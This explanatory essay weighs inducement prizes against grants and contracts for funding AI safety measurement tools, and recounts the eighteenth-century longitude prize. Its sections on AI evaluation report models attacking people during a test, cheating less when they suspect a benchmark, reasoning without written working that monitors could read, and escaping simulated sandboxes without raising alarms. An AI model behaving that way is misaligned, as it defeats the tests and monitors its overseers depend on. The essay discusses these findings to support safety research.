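# Can inducement prizes speed up the development of AI safety measurement tools?

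## What are inducement prizes, and which AI safety tools might they pay for?

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for meeting a stated goal. The hotel owner Raymond Orteig offered one in 1919 for the first non-stop flight between New York and Paris, and Charles Lindbergh won it in 1927. Sponsors have used such prizes since at least 1714, when the British government offered one for a way to find longitude at sea. The prizes have mostly rewarded machines and feats whose success an observer could see. They could in principle also pay for tools that measure what an AI system can do, what it tends to do and how it works inside.

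*Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022), by the research group AI Impacts, lists past prizes that had a well-specified goal, reachable mainly through intellectual or technological progress, and a sum that the sponsor named before anyone had reached the goal. The sums range from about $15,000 to $100 million in 2022 dollars. AI Impacts spent 10 to 12 hours on the list and calls it incomplete, so it is a better guide to what counts as a prize than to how often prizes succeed. A British government paper that AI Impacts quotes describes two designs, one rewarding whoever meets the challenge first and the other whoever meets it most effectively. Orteig's prize, for a nonstop flight between New York and Paris, used the first design. Measurement tools rarely have such a clear endpoint, so their sponsors have to rank entries by performance or set a threshold themselves.

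### Other ways to pay for research

A recognition prize such as the Nobel honours past work, and its committee publishes no target in advance. A grant pays for work before it is done. For example, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving invited proposals for new AI evaluations and published detailed criteria for a good one, much as a prize sponsor would, but it chose whom to fund based on their proposals. If a resulting evaluation disappoints, the funder bears the loss.

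In a procurement contract, the buyer picks a supplier and agrees on a price for a defined good or service, as NASA did in 2008 when it hired SpaceX to fly cargo to the International Space Station. A patent needs no sponsor because the inventor's income comes from customers. The state grants the inventor a temporary right to exclude competitors, as Britain did in 1769 for James Watt's improved steam engine. A bug bounty pays outsiders for each fault they report in an existing product. Netscape started one for its web browser in 1995, and any number of people could earn rewards.

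An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy, or subsidise purchases of, a future product that meets a set specification. Donors made one for pneumococcal vaccines in 2009. The developer earns money on each unit customers take, whereas a prize winner collects the full sum even if nobody uses the invention.

Economists sort these arrangements into push and pull funding. Push funding, such as grants and salaries, pays for effort beforehand. Pull funding, such as prizes and purchase promises, pays for results. A procurement contract can be either, depending on whether the buyer covers the supplier's costs or pays only on delivery. Pull funding moves the risk of failure from the sponsor to the people doing the work, but the sponsor must be able to recognise success. This is easy when the prize is for a flight, but a sponsor paying for a measuring instrument needs some way to measure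 how well it works.

### The tools

A measurement tool here is any method that yields evidence about an AI system's abilities, tendencies or internal workings. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, distinguishes between auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

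Much of the auditing consists of evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do. Some evaluations test for dangerous capabilities. Cybench, for example, gives a model multi-step computer security exercises, the hardest of which take people days. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 systems, in fields that include cyberattack, chemistry and biology, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses weapons risks separately from cybersecurity. A low score on an easy test can help to rule out a danger, but Coefficient Giving also wants tests on which a high score would be compelling evidence that the model could cause serious harm. Those tests need much harder tasks, ideally ones that take world-class experts days.

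A model may seldom use an ability it has, so evaluators also test its tendencies by putting it in a situation and recording what it does. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulation. The model often attacked even in versions where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

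An interpretability tool explains or predicts a model's behaviour from the internal numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. Anthropic uses such tools when it audits its own models. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with these tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge then scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the internal readouts connect a given state, such as recognising that it is being tested, to something the model later does.

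Monitors work while the model is in use. A monitor is commonly a second AI model that reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it doing something undesirable.

### What a reliable instrument needs

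The best-studied AI measurement is probably the time horizon, which the non-profit evaluator METR publishes for each leading model. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. It then fits a curve for each model. If t is the human time for a task and h the model's time horizon, the estimated chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

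where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so a horizon of five hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

Repeatability means that a second team applying the instrument to the same model gets the same result. This is hard to achieve with AI models because the same prompt can produce different behaviour from one run to the next. Results also change with the prompts and the scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Coefficient Giving therefore asks evaluators to document all of these factors.

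Validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers intend, so scores on a valid test should track real-world performance. A repeatable instrument can still have poor validity, as the time horizon shows. The formula above assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then rose roughly as METR had assumed. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

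A user also needs to know how wrong the instrument is likely to be. METR's original analysis treated the human time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the results. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizon of an individual model was much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift it by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time horizon is therefore a decent guide to the trend, but a poor way to tell whether a particular model has crossed a given threshold, which is what a regulator would usually want to know.

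A tool that detects something, such as a monitor or a test for hidden behaviour, can miss real cases or raise false alarms. Measuring these two error rates requires ground truth, the known correct answers against which the tool's output is scored. Nobody has ground truth about the hidden tendencies of an ordinary commercial model, which is why people want the tool. Researchers therefore test tools on planted properties, hidden behaviours that they deliberately train into a model. A password-locked model, for example, displays a certain ability only when the prompt contains a secret word. Its makers know the ability is there, so they can check whether a tool finds it.

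Suppose a sponsor prepares 100 models and plants a behaviour in 50, and an entrant's tool flags 45 of those 50 and 5 of the clean models. The tool detects 90% of cases and has a false alarm rate of 10%. Among 1,000 models of which 10 have the behaviour, it would flag 9 of the 10 and 99 of the 990 clean models, so only 9 of its 108 alarms would be correct. A user who knows the error rates can work this out beforehand. But applying those rates to real models assumes that planted behaviours are about as hard to find as ones that arise by accident.

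Sponsors also need private test sets, which they withhold from entrants so that nobody can tailor an entry to them. Coefficient Giving advises test makers to hold back a representative set of items and compare scores on the public and private items, since a wide gap suggests that a model has learned the public items. Keeping items from the public may not be enough. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, when it reported a score of 25% for its model o3.

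### Measurement is falling behind capability

Several AI companies have made "if-then" commitments to pause, tighten security or take some other agreed step if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. These commitments only work if tests can reliably show when a model has reached that level. Coefficient Giving argued in its call for proposals that capability evaluations were not mature enough to do this. It wrote that when o3 was a leading model, and AI capabilities have advanced a great deal since.

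One problem is that tests become too easy for new models. In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its updated suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. By March, this had made estimates very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the estimated horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model passes nearly everything, the estimate depends on the few tasks it fails, and METR had only guessed how long a person would need for many of the longest tasks.

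METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but many of them have no answer that a computer can check. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues stated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure". In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. People still have to do much of the work of inventing evaluations, but a sponsor planning a contest that runs for several years should not assume that will last.

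The other problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, which can change how it behaves. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it. In its own audit, Anthropic looked for internal signs that awareness had shaped a substantive choice and found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for its Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, the company did not estimate how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

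Evidence on that point is thin and somewhat surprising. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose pushed the results in opposite directions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%).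 The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The Fable 5.2 result seems to conflict with the OpenAI finding, but the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the two may be consistent. Either way, a model's score on a test of tendencies depends partly on what it infers the test is for.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on the model writing it down. A Chinese-language account of the AISI tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. AISI also had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts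 got out without raising an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and it reflects the model's skill at escaping as well as the monitor's failure to detect escapes. A buyer of monitors would still want this kind of figure, and it worsened within a few model generations.

### Three separate questions

To judge whether prizes are a good way to get better tools, we need to know whether they attract effort, produce tools sooner, and produce reliable tools. Entry numbers, hours worked and money spent measure the effort a prize attracts, provided that the entrants would otherwise have been doing something else. It is harder to tell whether a prize produced a tool sooner, because nobody can directly observe what would have happened without it. A contest can draw hundreds of teams and still produce in June what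 a company would have released in July. The winning tool may also be unreliable, because the sponsor's test may not measure what it is meant to, and a monitor that works on this year's models may miss most of what next year's models do.

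## When should a prize work better than a grant or a contract?

Economists think the answer depends mostly on what the sponsor and the researchers each know. Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, built the first formal model for choosing between patents, prizes and research contracts when researchers know more than the sponsor. If both sides knew the cost and value of every project, the sponsor could simply pick the most valuable projects and pay for them on delivery, as Gallini and Scotchmer (2002) explain in *Intellectual Property*. A patent would do worse, because its owner can charge a monopoly price that some people who would benefit from the invention cannot afford.

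### Who knows what

A prize can motivate researchers as well as a patent can, without the monopoly price, when the sponsor knows what the invention is worth. Gallini and Scotchmer give the example of military equipment, whose value the buyer decides. Patents become more attractive when researchers have a better idea of the value than the sponsor does. A firm that misjudges demand loses its own money, so it has a reason to choose projects carefully. A prize sponsor has to estimate the value in advance. If the estimate is too low, few people enter, and if it is too high, the entrants may together spend more than the solution is worth. A government institute that wants a monitor for its own use is in much the same position as the military buyer, but a donor who hopes that AI companies will adopt a tool has to guess at demand.

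According to a summary by Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that designs and runs prizes, Wright's model implies that a contract or grant suits incremental work that will probably succeed, while a prize or patent is better when the sponsor does not know how much the research will cost. The model also implies that prizes do best on problems that are difficult but have a reasonable chance of being solved, in fields where few people can do the research or the sponsor does not know how many can.

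The sponsor may also be unable to judge the researchers. *AI safety prizes* (Delaney) gives this as a reason for prizes, since applicants know things about their own prospects that they cannot easily prove. *Push or Pull?* (Rietzke and Chen, 2019) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from a model with one funder and one researcher. In the model, success depends on the researcher's ability, effort, and investment in things like equipment, and the funder can always observe the investment. If the funder can also observe effort but not ability, the best scheme is a pure grant. If the funder can judge ability but not effort, the best scheme is a prize equal to the full value of success to the funder, combined with an entry fee so that the researcher does not keep the whole gain.

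Suppose a project costs $1 million, and a weak researcher has a 20% chance of success and a strong one 50%. The prize must be at least $5 million for the weak researcher to break even. The strong researcher would then win $2.5 million on average, $1.5 million more than the project costs. A $1 million grant would cost the funder the same for either researcher. When the funder can't observe ability or effort, a grant alone may still be best for the least able researchers, but the most able should always have some prize to aim for.

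The two views conflict less than they seem to. Rietzke and Chen assume the funder has already found a researcher, and they leave out competition. Delaney considers a funder that does not know whom to approach. An open prize helps such a funder find someone, but it risks overpaying the winner.

Grant makers can also encourage effort they cannot observe. Gallini and Scotchmer point out that scientists who take a grant and do little will struggle to get the next one, so a series of grants works much like a series of prizes. The prospect of another grant gives the funder less influence over a newcomer who doesn't plan to apply again, such as a software engineer who wants to spend three months on one interpretability problem.

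### How many teams should compete

Anyone can enter an open prize, so each team has to consider what its rivals will spend. In the simplest contest model, n equal teams compete for a prize V, and each team's chance of winning is its share of everything the teams spend. The teams are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average profit. If one team spends x and each of its rivals spends y, its expected profit is

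V · x / (x + (n − 1)y) − x

The team keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. Because the teams are equal, they all end up spending the same amount:

x = V(n − 1) / n²

With a prize of $10 million and five teams, each team spends $1.6 million and together they spend $8 million.

| Teams | Each team spends | All teams spend | Each team's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
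| 2 | $2.5 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| 5 | $1.6 million | $8 million | $400,000 |
| 10 | $900,000 | $9 million | $100,000 |
| 20 | $475,000 | $9.5 million | $25,000 |

As more teams enter, their total spending approaches the value of the prize, but each team spends less and expects to earn very little. If each team first had to spend $500,000 on staff and computing to take part, five teams would each lose money on average, so only four would enter.

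*Distribution-Free Equilibrium in Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) analyses a contest that looks more like research. Players pay a fixed cost for each attempt, the quality of each attempt is random, and the player with the best accepted result wins. When attempts are unlimited, the players' total spending equals the prize. Adding players therefore doesn't raise total spending, and each player settles for a worse result than they would with fewer rivals.

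In *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) studied research tournaments, in which a sponsor promises a fixed sum to whoever produces the best innovation. Sponsors need tournaments because they often cannot observe researchers' work, and a court cannot verify the quality of the result, so an ordinary contract would be unenforceable. A tournament sponsor has to pay somebody, so it gains nothing by pretending that the winning entry is poor. Taylor found that the sponsor should limit entry, because each researcher works less as the number of contestants grows.

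Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, found in 755 software contests that most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. A large number of entrants may therefore be less of a problem for a sponsor that needs only one excellent tool. A sponsor that wants to limit entry could hold a qualifying round. Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, suggest auctioning the right to enter, which should keep out teams with little chance and recover some of the money if the prize is too large.

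In the simple model, teams never spend more in total than the prize, but real contestants sometimes do. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a reusable craft that could carry a person to the edge of space, and its contestants together reportedly spent $100 million. Winning was presumably worth more to them than the prize money because of the publicity or future business it would bring. Challenge Works counts such spending as a benefit of prizes, but Brennan and colleagues note that it could also be a sign of waste.

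### How much sooner the work gets done

Extra spending helps the sponsor only if it brings a better tool or an earlier one. Suppose each team succeeds at a constant rate λ a year, independently of the others. The rates of n teams add up, so the expected wait for the first success is 1/(nλ). If λ = 0.1, the expected wait is five years with two teams and two years with five teams. Adding another five teams would shorten it by only one year.

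This calculation underestimates the wait if the prize stays the same size, because each team spends less when more teams compete. Suppose two teams would each spend $2.5 million competing for a $10 million prize, and that this spending gives each team a λ of 0.1. If λ is proportional to spending, five teams would spend $1.6 million each and have a λ of 0.064, so the expected wait would be about three years instead of two. However many teams joined, the expected wait would never fall below two and a half years, because their total spending would never exceed $10 million.

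Teams may also fail for the same reason. At the original rate of 0.1, two independent teams have a 63% chance of at least one success within five years, and five teams have a 92% chance. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that some obstacle blocks every team, such as no existing method being able to find the behaviour in question. The chances then drop to 32% and 46%, so the three extra teams add 14 percentage points instead of 29.

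Duplicated work has a similar effect. If five teams use only two methods, and teams with the same method always succeed or fail together, the expected wait goes back to five years. *The simple economics of research portfolios* points out that parallel research is not necessarily wasteful, because nobody knows beforehand which project will work. But teams of similar ability whose projects carry highly correlated risks will tend to duplicate each other's successes. A sponsor therefore gains more from a new method than from another team using one already in use.

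A prize can also encourage secrecy, since a team that publishes a useful result helps its rivals. A team may even benefit from hiding a failed experiment, because rivals could waste months repeating it. This secrecy could be a serious drawback for interpretability and evaluations, where researchers rely on each other's software and test models. Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the teams share what they found. Netflix did something similar in its $1 million contest to improve film recommendations, paying $50,000 progress prizes each year and running a discussion board where competitors exchanged information.

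The waiting-time formula applies to a prize that stays open until somebody wins. A prize can instead have a fixed deadline, which lets the sponsor describe the goal more loosely but may produce no satisfactory entry (comment on the forum post *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*). With five independent teams and λ = 0.1, there would be a 37% chance that no team succeeds within two years.

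### Paying for work years later

Entrants for a prize have to finance the work themselves. Suppose a team spends $1 million now for a 20% chance of winning in three years. Its cost of capital, the yearly return that its lenders or investors require, is 20%. To break even, it needs a prize V such that

0.2 × V / 1.2³ = $1 million

which makes V about $8.6 million. If capital cost nothing, $5 million would be enough. A team that dislikes risk would want more than $8.6 million, because four times out of five it gets nothing back, and some researchers could not raise the first million on any terms. Prizes therefore favour companies and people whose employers already pay their salaries.

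Delaney argued in a 2026 essay that paying a prize later instead of a grant today could be an advantage for philanthropists with fast-growing investments. The money stays invested until the prize is due, and Delaney thinks it could easily more than double by then. A commenter replied that this helps only if the donor expects a higher return than the entrants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, an entrant values £2 million next year no more than £1 million today.

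In the financing example, the choice between a prize and grants depends on the donor's rate of return. Suppose five such teams enter and exactly one will win, so the sponsor will owe $8.6 million in three years. A donor who earns 20% a year has to set aside $5 million today, the same as the cost of five $1 million grants. A donor who earns 40% needs only $3.1 million, but one who earns 5% needs $7.5 million and would find grants much cheaper.

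So the argument works best when the donor owns shares in a booming AI company and the entrants give up little by waiting, as with university groups that have salaried staff and spare computing time. It works badly for start-ups and for independent researchers living on savings. Entrants must also trust that the money will be there. Delaney advises sponsors to place it in a reputable fund with very little risk of bankruptcy. Gallini and Scotchmer, discussing proposed vaccine prizes, warn that a sponsor can also easily find reasons not to pay.

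Delaney also mentions that advanced AI systems may be able to help judge the entries by the time a prize is due, whereas grant applications take up scarce expert time now.

### What entrants neglect

Teams that can afford to enter will still concentrate on whatever the rules reward. In the model in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a worker's burden depends on the total attention given to all parts of a job, so higher pay for one part draws attention away from the rest. One of their examples is paying teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the fixed wage these critics preferred can be best even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. The harder it is to measure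 the other parts of a job, the weaker the incentive should be on the part that is easy to measure.

A prize is an especially strong incentive of this kind, because a team that narrowly loses may get nothing. A contest for tools that detect planted behaviours, for example, might score each tool by how many of 100 test models it classifies correctly. The sponsor would also like the tool to find behaviours that arise by accident, be cheap to run and come with clear instructions. None of these would affect the score, so a team that spent a month on them would have a month less to improve its score. A grant holder can spend that month on them, but is also under less pressure to finish.

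The harm from this depends on whether the tasks compete for attention. Rietzke and Chen note that when tasks complement each other, a stronger incentive for one also increases effort on the others. A better understanding of how models store hidden goals would make a tool more useful in practice as well as raise its score, while adjusting the tool to quirks of the 100 test models would only raise its score.

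One remedy is to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another. A sponsor could offer a prize for accuracy on the test models and pay a separate team a fixed fee to try the best tools on ordinary models.

A sponsor can also let the winner profit from the invention afterwards. *A theory of grand innovation prizes* (Galasso, Mitchell and Virág, 2018) models large prizes whose winners may also hold patents. In Challenge Works' account of the model, the cash encourages performance on the stated target, and the prospect of sales encourages qualities the sponsor could not write into the rules, such as ease of use. Letting the winner profit helps less if the makers of a safety tool give it away, or if buyers cannot tell whether it works.

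The sponsor can also offer the inventor further work. Che, Iossa and Rey (2020), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, found that when a sponsor wants both a new idea and its efficient implementation, the best scheme relies mainly on a follow-on contract, with a cash prize as a supplement. The sponsor favours the inventor when awarding that contract if the idea turns out to be valuable enough. For an AI monitor, the contract might cover installation and updates for new models.

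### Conditions that favour a prize

In Brennan and colleagues' comparison, a patent suits cases where nobody can specify the need in advance and inventors are well placed to bear the risk. A prize suits a sponsor that knows what it needs but not which technology will provide it, and that can take on the risk that the invention earns little in the market. Entrants still bear the risk that the research costs more than they expected.

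Their model also limits how much a sponsor should offer. Let T be the probability that a team would have built the tool without a prize. Let G be the extra value to the sponsor of having this tool instead of whatever else the team would have made. If the sponsor can bear the risk at no cost, the prize should be less than

(1 − T) × G

With G at $20 million and T at 60%, the limit is $8 million. That is less than the $8.6 million the teams in the financing example need, so the sponsor should not run the contest. If the team would certainly have built the tool anyway, no prize is worth offering.

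In theory, therefore, a prize should work better than a grant or a contract when the sponsor can describe the result and check it cheaply, but cannot predict who will achieve it or how. That result should capture most of what makes the tool useful. There should also be several capable teams that have different methods, can pay their own costs, and are unlikely to do the work without the prize.

Delaney thinks monitors could meet these conditions fairly well. A sponsor could ask for a weak model that flags a stronger model's malicious actions with some minimum reliability, within a fixed computing budget. Some interpretability problems also have answers that are easy to check, although Delaney warns that a prize for a particular approach could become much less relevant within a year if researchers turn to other approaches. A new evaluation for dangerous capabilities seems less suited to a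 prize, because much of its value depends on expert judgement about whether the tasks resemble real threats.

Sponsors can also combine the two kinds of funding. Gallini and Scotchmer conclude that when several firms could do the work and the sponsor does not know which is most efficient, the best scheme mixes fixed payments with prizes. In the financing example, a sponsor that paid half of each team's $1 million cost up front could cut the prize from $8.6 million to $4.3 million. More researchers could then afford to enter, and they would still have a reason to finish.

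## What did the longitude prizes achieve, and why did they end in a dispute?

The British longitude scheme mixed grants with prizes, as economists would later recommend, although Parliament had not planned this in 1714. By the late 1760s navigators had two methods that worked at sea, though one was still too expensive for most ships. By then the judges were also in a bitter dispute with the clockmaker John Harrison. From 1765 both sides accepted that his watch had passed the sea trial required by law, but they disagreed about whether one accurate watch was enough to earn the full £20,000.

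### The problem and the 1714 Act

Sailors could already find their latitude, the distance north or south of the equator, from the height of the Sun or a star. To find their longitude, the distance east or west, they had to compare the local time with the time at their port of departure. The Earth turns through 360 degrees in 24 hours, so noon comes four minutes later for every degree a ship has travelled west. The Sun gives local time, but in 1714 nobody had a dependable way to know the time at the port.

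In 1707 a British fleet misjudged its course home and struck rocks off the Isles of Scilly, killing some 2,000 sailors. *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022), in the magazine Works in Progress, describes how two mathematicians, William Whiston and Humphrey Ditton, then lobbied Parliament for a reward. They hoped to win it with their own scheme, in which ships anchored at known positions would fire signals at set times.

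Parliament offered rewards for accuracy, whatever the method. The reward clause, which Royal Museums Greenwich transcribes in *Board of Longitude Inventors*, sets three levels of reward. The lowest was for a method accurate to one degree, or 60 geographical miles. The test was a voyage from Britain to the West Indies, which took about six weeks. The table shows how accurate a clock had to be to qualify for each level.

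| Reward | Largest error, in minutes of arc | Same error in time | Average drift per day over 42 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 60 | 240 seconds | 5.7 seconds |
| £15,000 | 40 | 160 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| £20,000 | 30 | 120 seconds | 2.9 seconds |

The clock could run fast or slow as long as it did so steadily, because a navigator who knew that it gained ten seconds every day could subtract them. Clockmakers call this steady gain or loss the rate. The last column shows how far the clock could stray, on average, from its expected rate. The best watches of the time were much less accurate.

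*Book spotlight* (2025), from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), reports that £20,000 was more than 600 years' wages for a skilled tradesman. It was a modest sum for the navy, less than half the cost of a large warship. The Act named about two dozen politicians, naval officers and scholars as commissioners, later known as the Board of Longitude. They could also pay smaller sums for promising experiments. The full reward was for a method "practicable and useful at sea", and the dispute was largely about what those words required.

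### Clocks and the Moon

Isaac Newton told Parliament that one possible way to find longitude was to use a watch that kept exact time. The Naval Historical Society of Australia quotes him explaining that nobody had yet made such a watch because a ship's movement, changes in temperature and humidity, and differences in gravity between latitudes would all make it inaccurate.

Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, had built clocks for use on land that kept time to within a second a month. In about 1726 he began adapting their principles to a clock for ships. His first sea clock, now called H1, went to Lisbon and back in 1736. On the way home he identified a headland that the officers had mistaken for another, showing that the ship was 60 miles off course. But History Today's *Longitude* describes evidence that the clock had reached Lisbon with an error far too large to win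 the prize.

Harrison found a basic flaw in his second clock before it went to trial, and he worked on the third for 19 years. His fourth timekeeper, H4, completed in 1759, looked like a large pocket watch. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, nobody in the 1750s regarded a pocket watch as a serious precision instrument. H4 ticked five times a second and had a large balance, the wheel that swings back and forth to regulate a watch.

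The rival method used the Moon as the clock. The Moon moves against the stars by about 13 degrees a day, so its distance from a given star indicates the time. Astronomers can calculate in advance the Greenwich time at which the Moon will reach each distance. The navigator measures the distance, corrects for how high the Moon and the star are in the sky, and looks up the Greenwich time in a table.

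Finding longitude from the Moon's position requires very precise observation. The Moon takes about two minutes to move one minute of arc, roughly a thirtieth of its own width, and two minutes of time correspond to half a degree of longitude. A measurement error of one minute of arc would therefore put the longitude off by half a degree, the most the top prize allowed. The method also needed tables predicting the Moon's motion, and for decades nobody could make them accurate enough. The German mathematician Tobias Mayer sent much better tables to Britain in 1755, and an improved set reached the Board in 1762.

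Nevil Maskelyne, an astronomer who became Astronomer Royal in 1765, tried Mayer's tables on a voyage to St Helena and became the method's leading supporter. From 1767 he published the *Nautical Almanac*, which gave navigators much of the calculation already done. According to Works in Progress, the lunar method was cheaper and better tested than Harrison's watch. But it did not work every day. In *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767), Harrison objected that the Moon was too near the Sun for six days a month. On another 13 days the navigator needed a star and a visible horizon at night, which Harrison thought next to impossible. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the gaps were real, and navigators still needed a good watch to keep time between observations.

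### Payments before success

The commissioners first met as a group in 1737, to discuss Harrison's clock. They agreed to give him £500 for a second one, half of it in advance. The Astronomer Royal's salary was then £100 a year. Jim Bennett's *The historian and the longitude* (2017) puts Harrison's grants at £4,000 by 1760. A navy account of January 1765, described in a Royal Museums Greenwich catalogue entry, lists £8,500 of spending on longitude experiments. By then, no one had received any of the three main rewards.

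These advances solved the financing problem that makes it hard for people without savings to compete for prizes. Harrison could not have borrowed against a prize that he might win thirty years later. They also meant that the Board had spent heavily on Harrison's approach well before it had to judge him. The Board paid for the lunar method too. The 1765 Act led to payments of £3,000 to Mayer's widow and £300 to the mathematician Leonhard Euler, whose work had helped Mayer. Harrison claimed in 1767 that the lunar method had cost the public at least £6,600.

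### The voyages to Jamaica and Barbados

In late 1761 Harrison's son William took H4 to Jamaica. He predicted the ship's arrival at Madeira more accurately than the crew did, and the captain asked to buy the Harrisons' next timekeeper. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, observers put the watch's error at Jamaica at five seconds, after allowing for the rate at which it gained or lost time. That is about 1¼ minutes of arc in longitude, and the top prize allowed up to 30.

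The Board decided that the trial was insufficient. An error of five seconds means little unless the judges know the true local time at both ends of the voyage. Harrison reported that two commissioners distrusted the observations at Portsmouth because someone had moved the instrument between morning and afternoon. He thought the objection showed that they did not understand the instrument. Three people checked the figures for the Board, which then declared that the watch had failed. The Board had refused Harrison's requests to name a checker himself and to see the calculations. When he saw them three years later, he concluded that two proved nothing and the third was in his favour.

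In 1763 Parliament passed an Act to encourage John Harrison to publish his design. It offered him £5,000, according to the bookseller Book Addiction, but he feared publication would delay the main prize, and he received none of the money.

The Board planned the second voyage more carefully. It sent Maskelyne ahead to Barbados to establish the island's longitude by observing Jupiter's moons, whose eclipses astronomers can see at the same moment from different places. This gave the judges a reference value that did not depend on the watch. The watch's box had several locks, with separate keys. The Board also used the voyage to test Mayer's tables and a chair, designed by Christopher Irwin, that was supposed to keep an observer steady enough to watch Jupiter's moons from a ship.

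William Harrison asked for a written promise that success would earn the reward. By his father's account, Lord Sandwich, presiding over the Board, replied that this would be "mere Tautology", since the Board's instructions already implied it. William reached Barbados with the watch, H4, in May 1764. Its error was 39.2 seconds, or 9.8 minutes of arc, about a third of what the top prize allowed. The Board confirmed the result in February 1765.

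### One good watch, or a method?

According to Bennett, the Board was troubled at this point because the Act promised money for a practicable method, but the test was a single voyage. The watch might have done well by chance, or because Harrison was a uniquely gifted craftsman. The Board had no detailed account of how he had made it, and could not tell whether ordinary watchmakers could produce others at a reasonable price.

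One successful watch was weak evidence that others built to Harrison's design would work. Even if only half of them would stay within the limit, one chosen at random would pass half the time. To be 95% confident that at least nine in ten would pass, the Board would have needed to test 29 watches without a failure, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. A second voyage with H4 made it less likely that H4 had been lucky, but did not show how a copy would perform. Someone judging an AI monitor that has worked on one model faces a similar difficulty.

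The Board therefore recommended splitting the reward, and Parliament made the split law in May 1765. Harrison would receive £10,000 once he had explained the watch and handed over his four timekeepers. He would get the rest, less earlier payments, after showing that the watch could be reproduced.

Harrison took H4 apart at his London house in August 1765 in front of Maskelyne and six experts the Board had appointed. They certified that he had explained everything to their satisfaction, and he received the first half of the reward. He complained that the Board had promised to keep the details confidential so that he could still seek rewards abroad. One of the experts published an account in the newspapers within a month, and the Board later published Harrison's drawings.

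The terms for the second half of the prize were vague. The Act required Harrison to make more watches, but he pointed out in his pamphlet that Parliament had specified neither how many nor how they would be tested. The Board took seven months to settle the number and another eleven to propose a trial. The watches would spend ten months with Maskelyne and two months on a ship anchored off the English coast, and the Board still would not promise to pay if they passed. Harrison added that such a trial would only prove that a man who had made one watch could make another.

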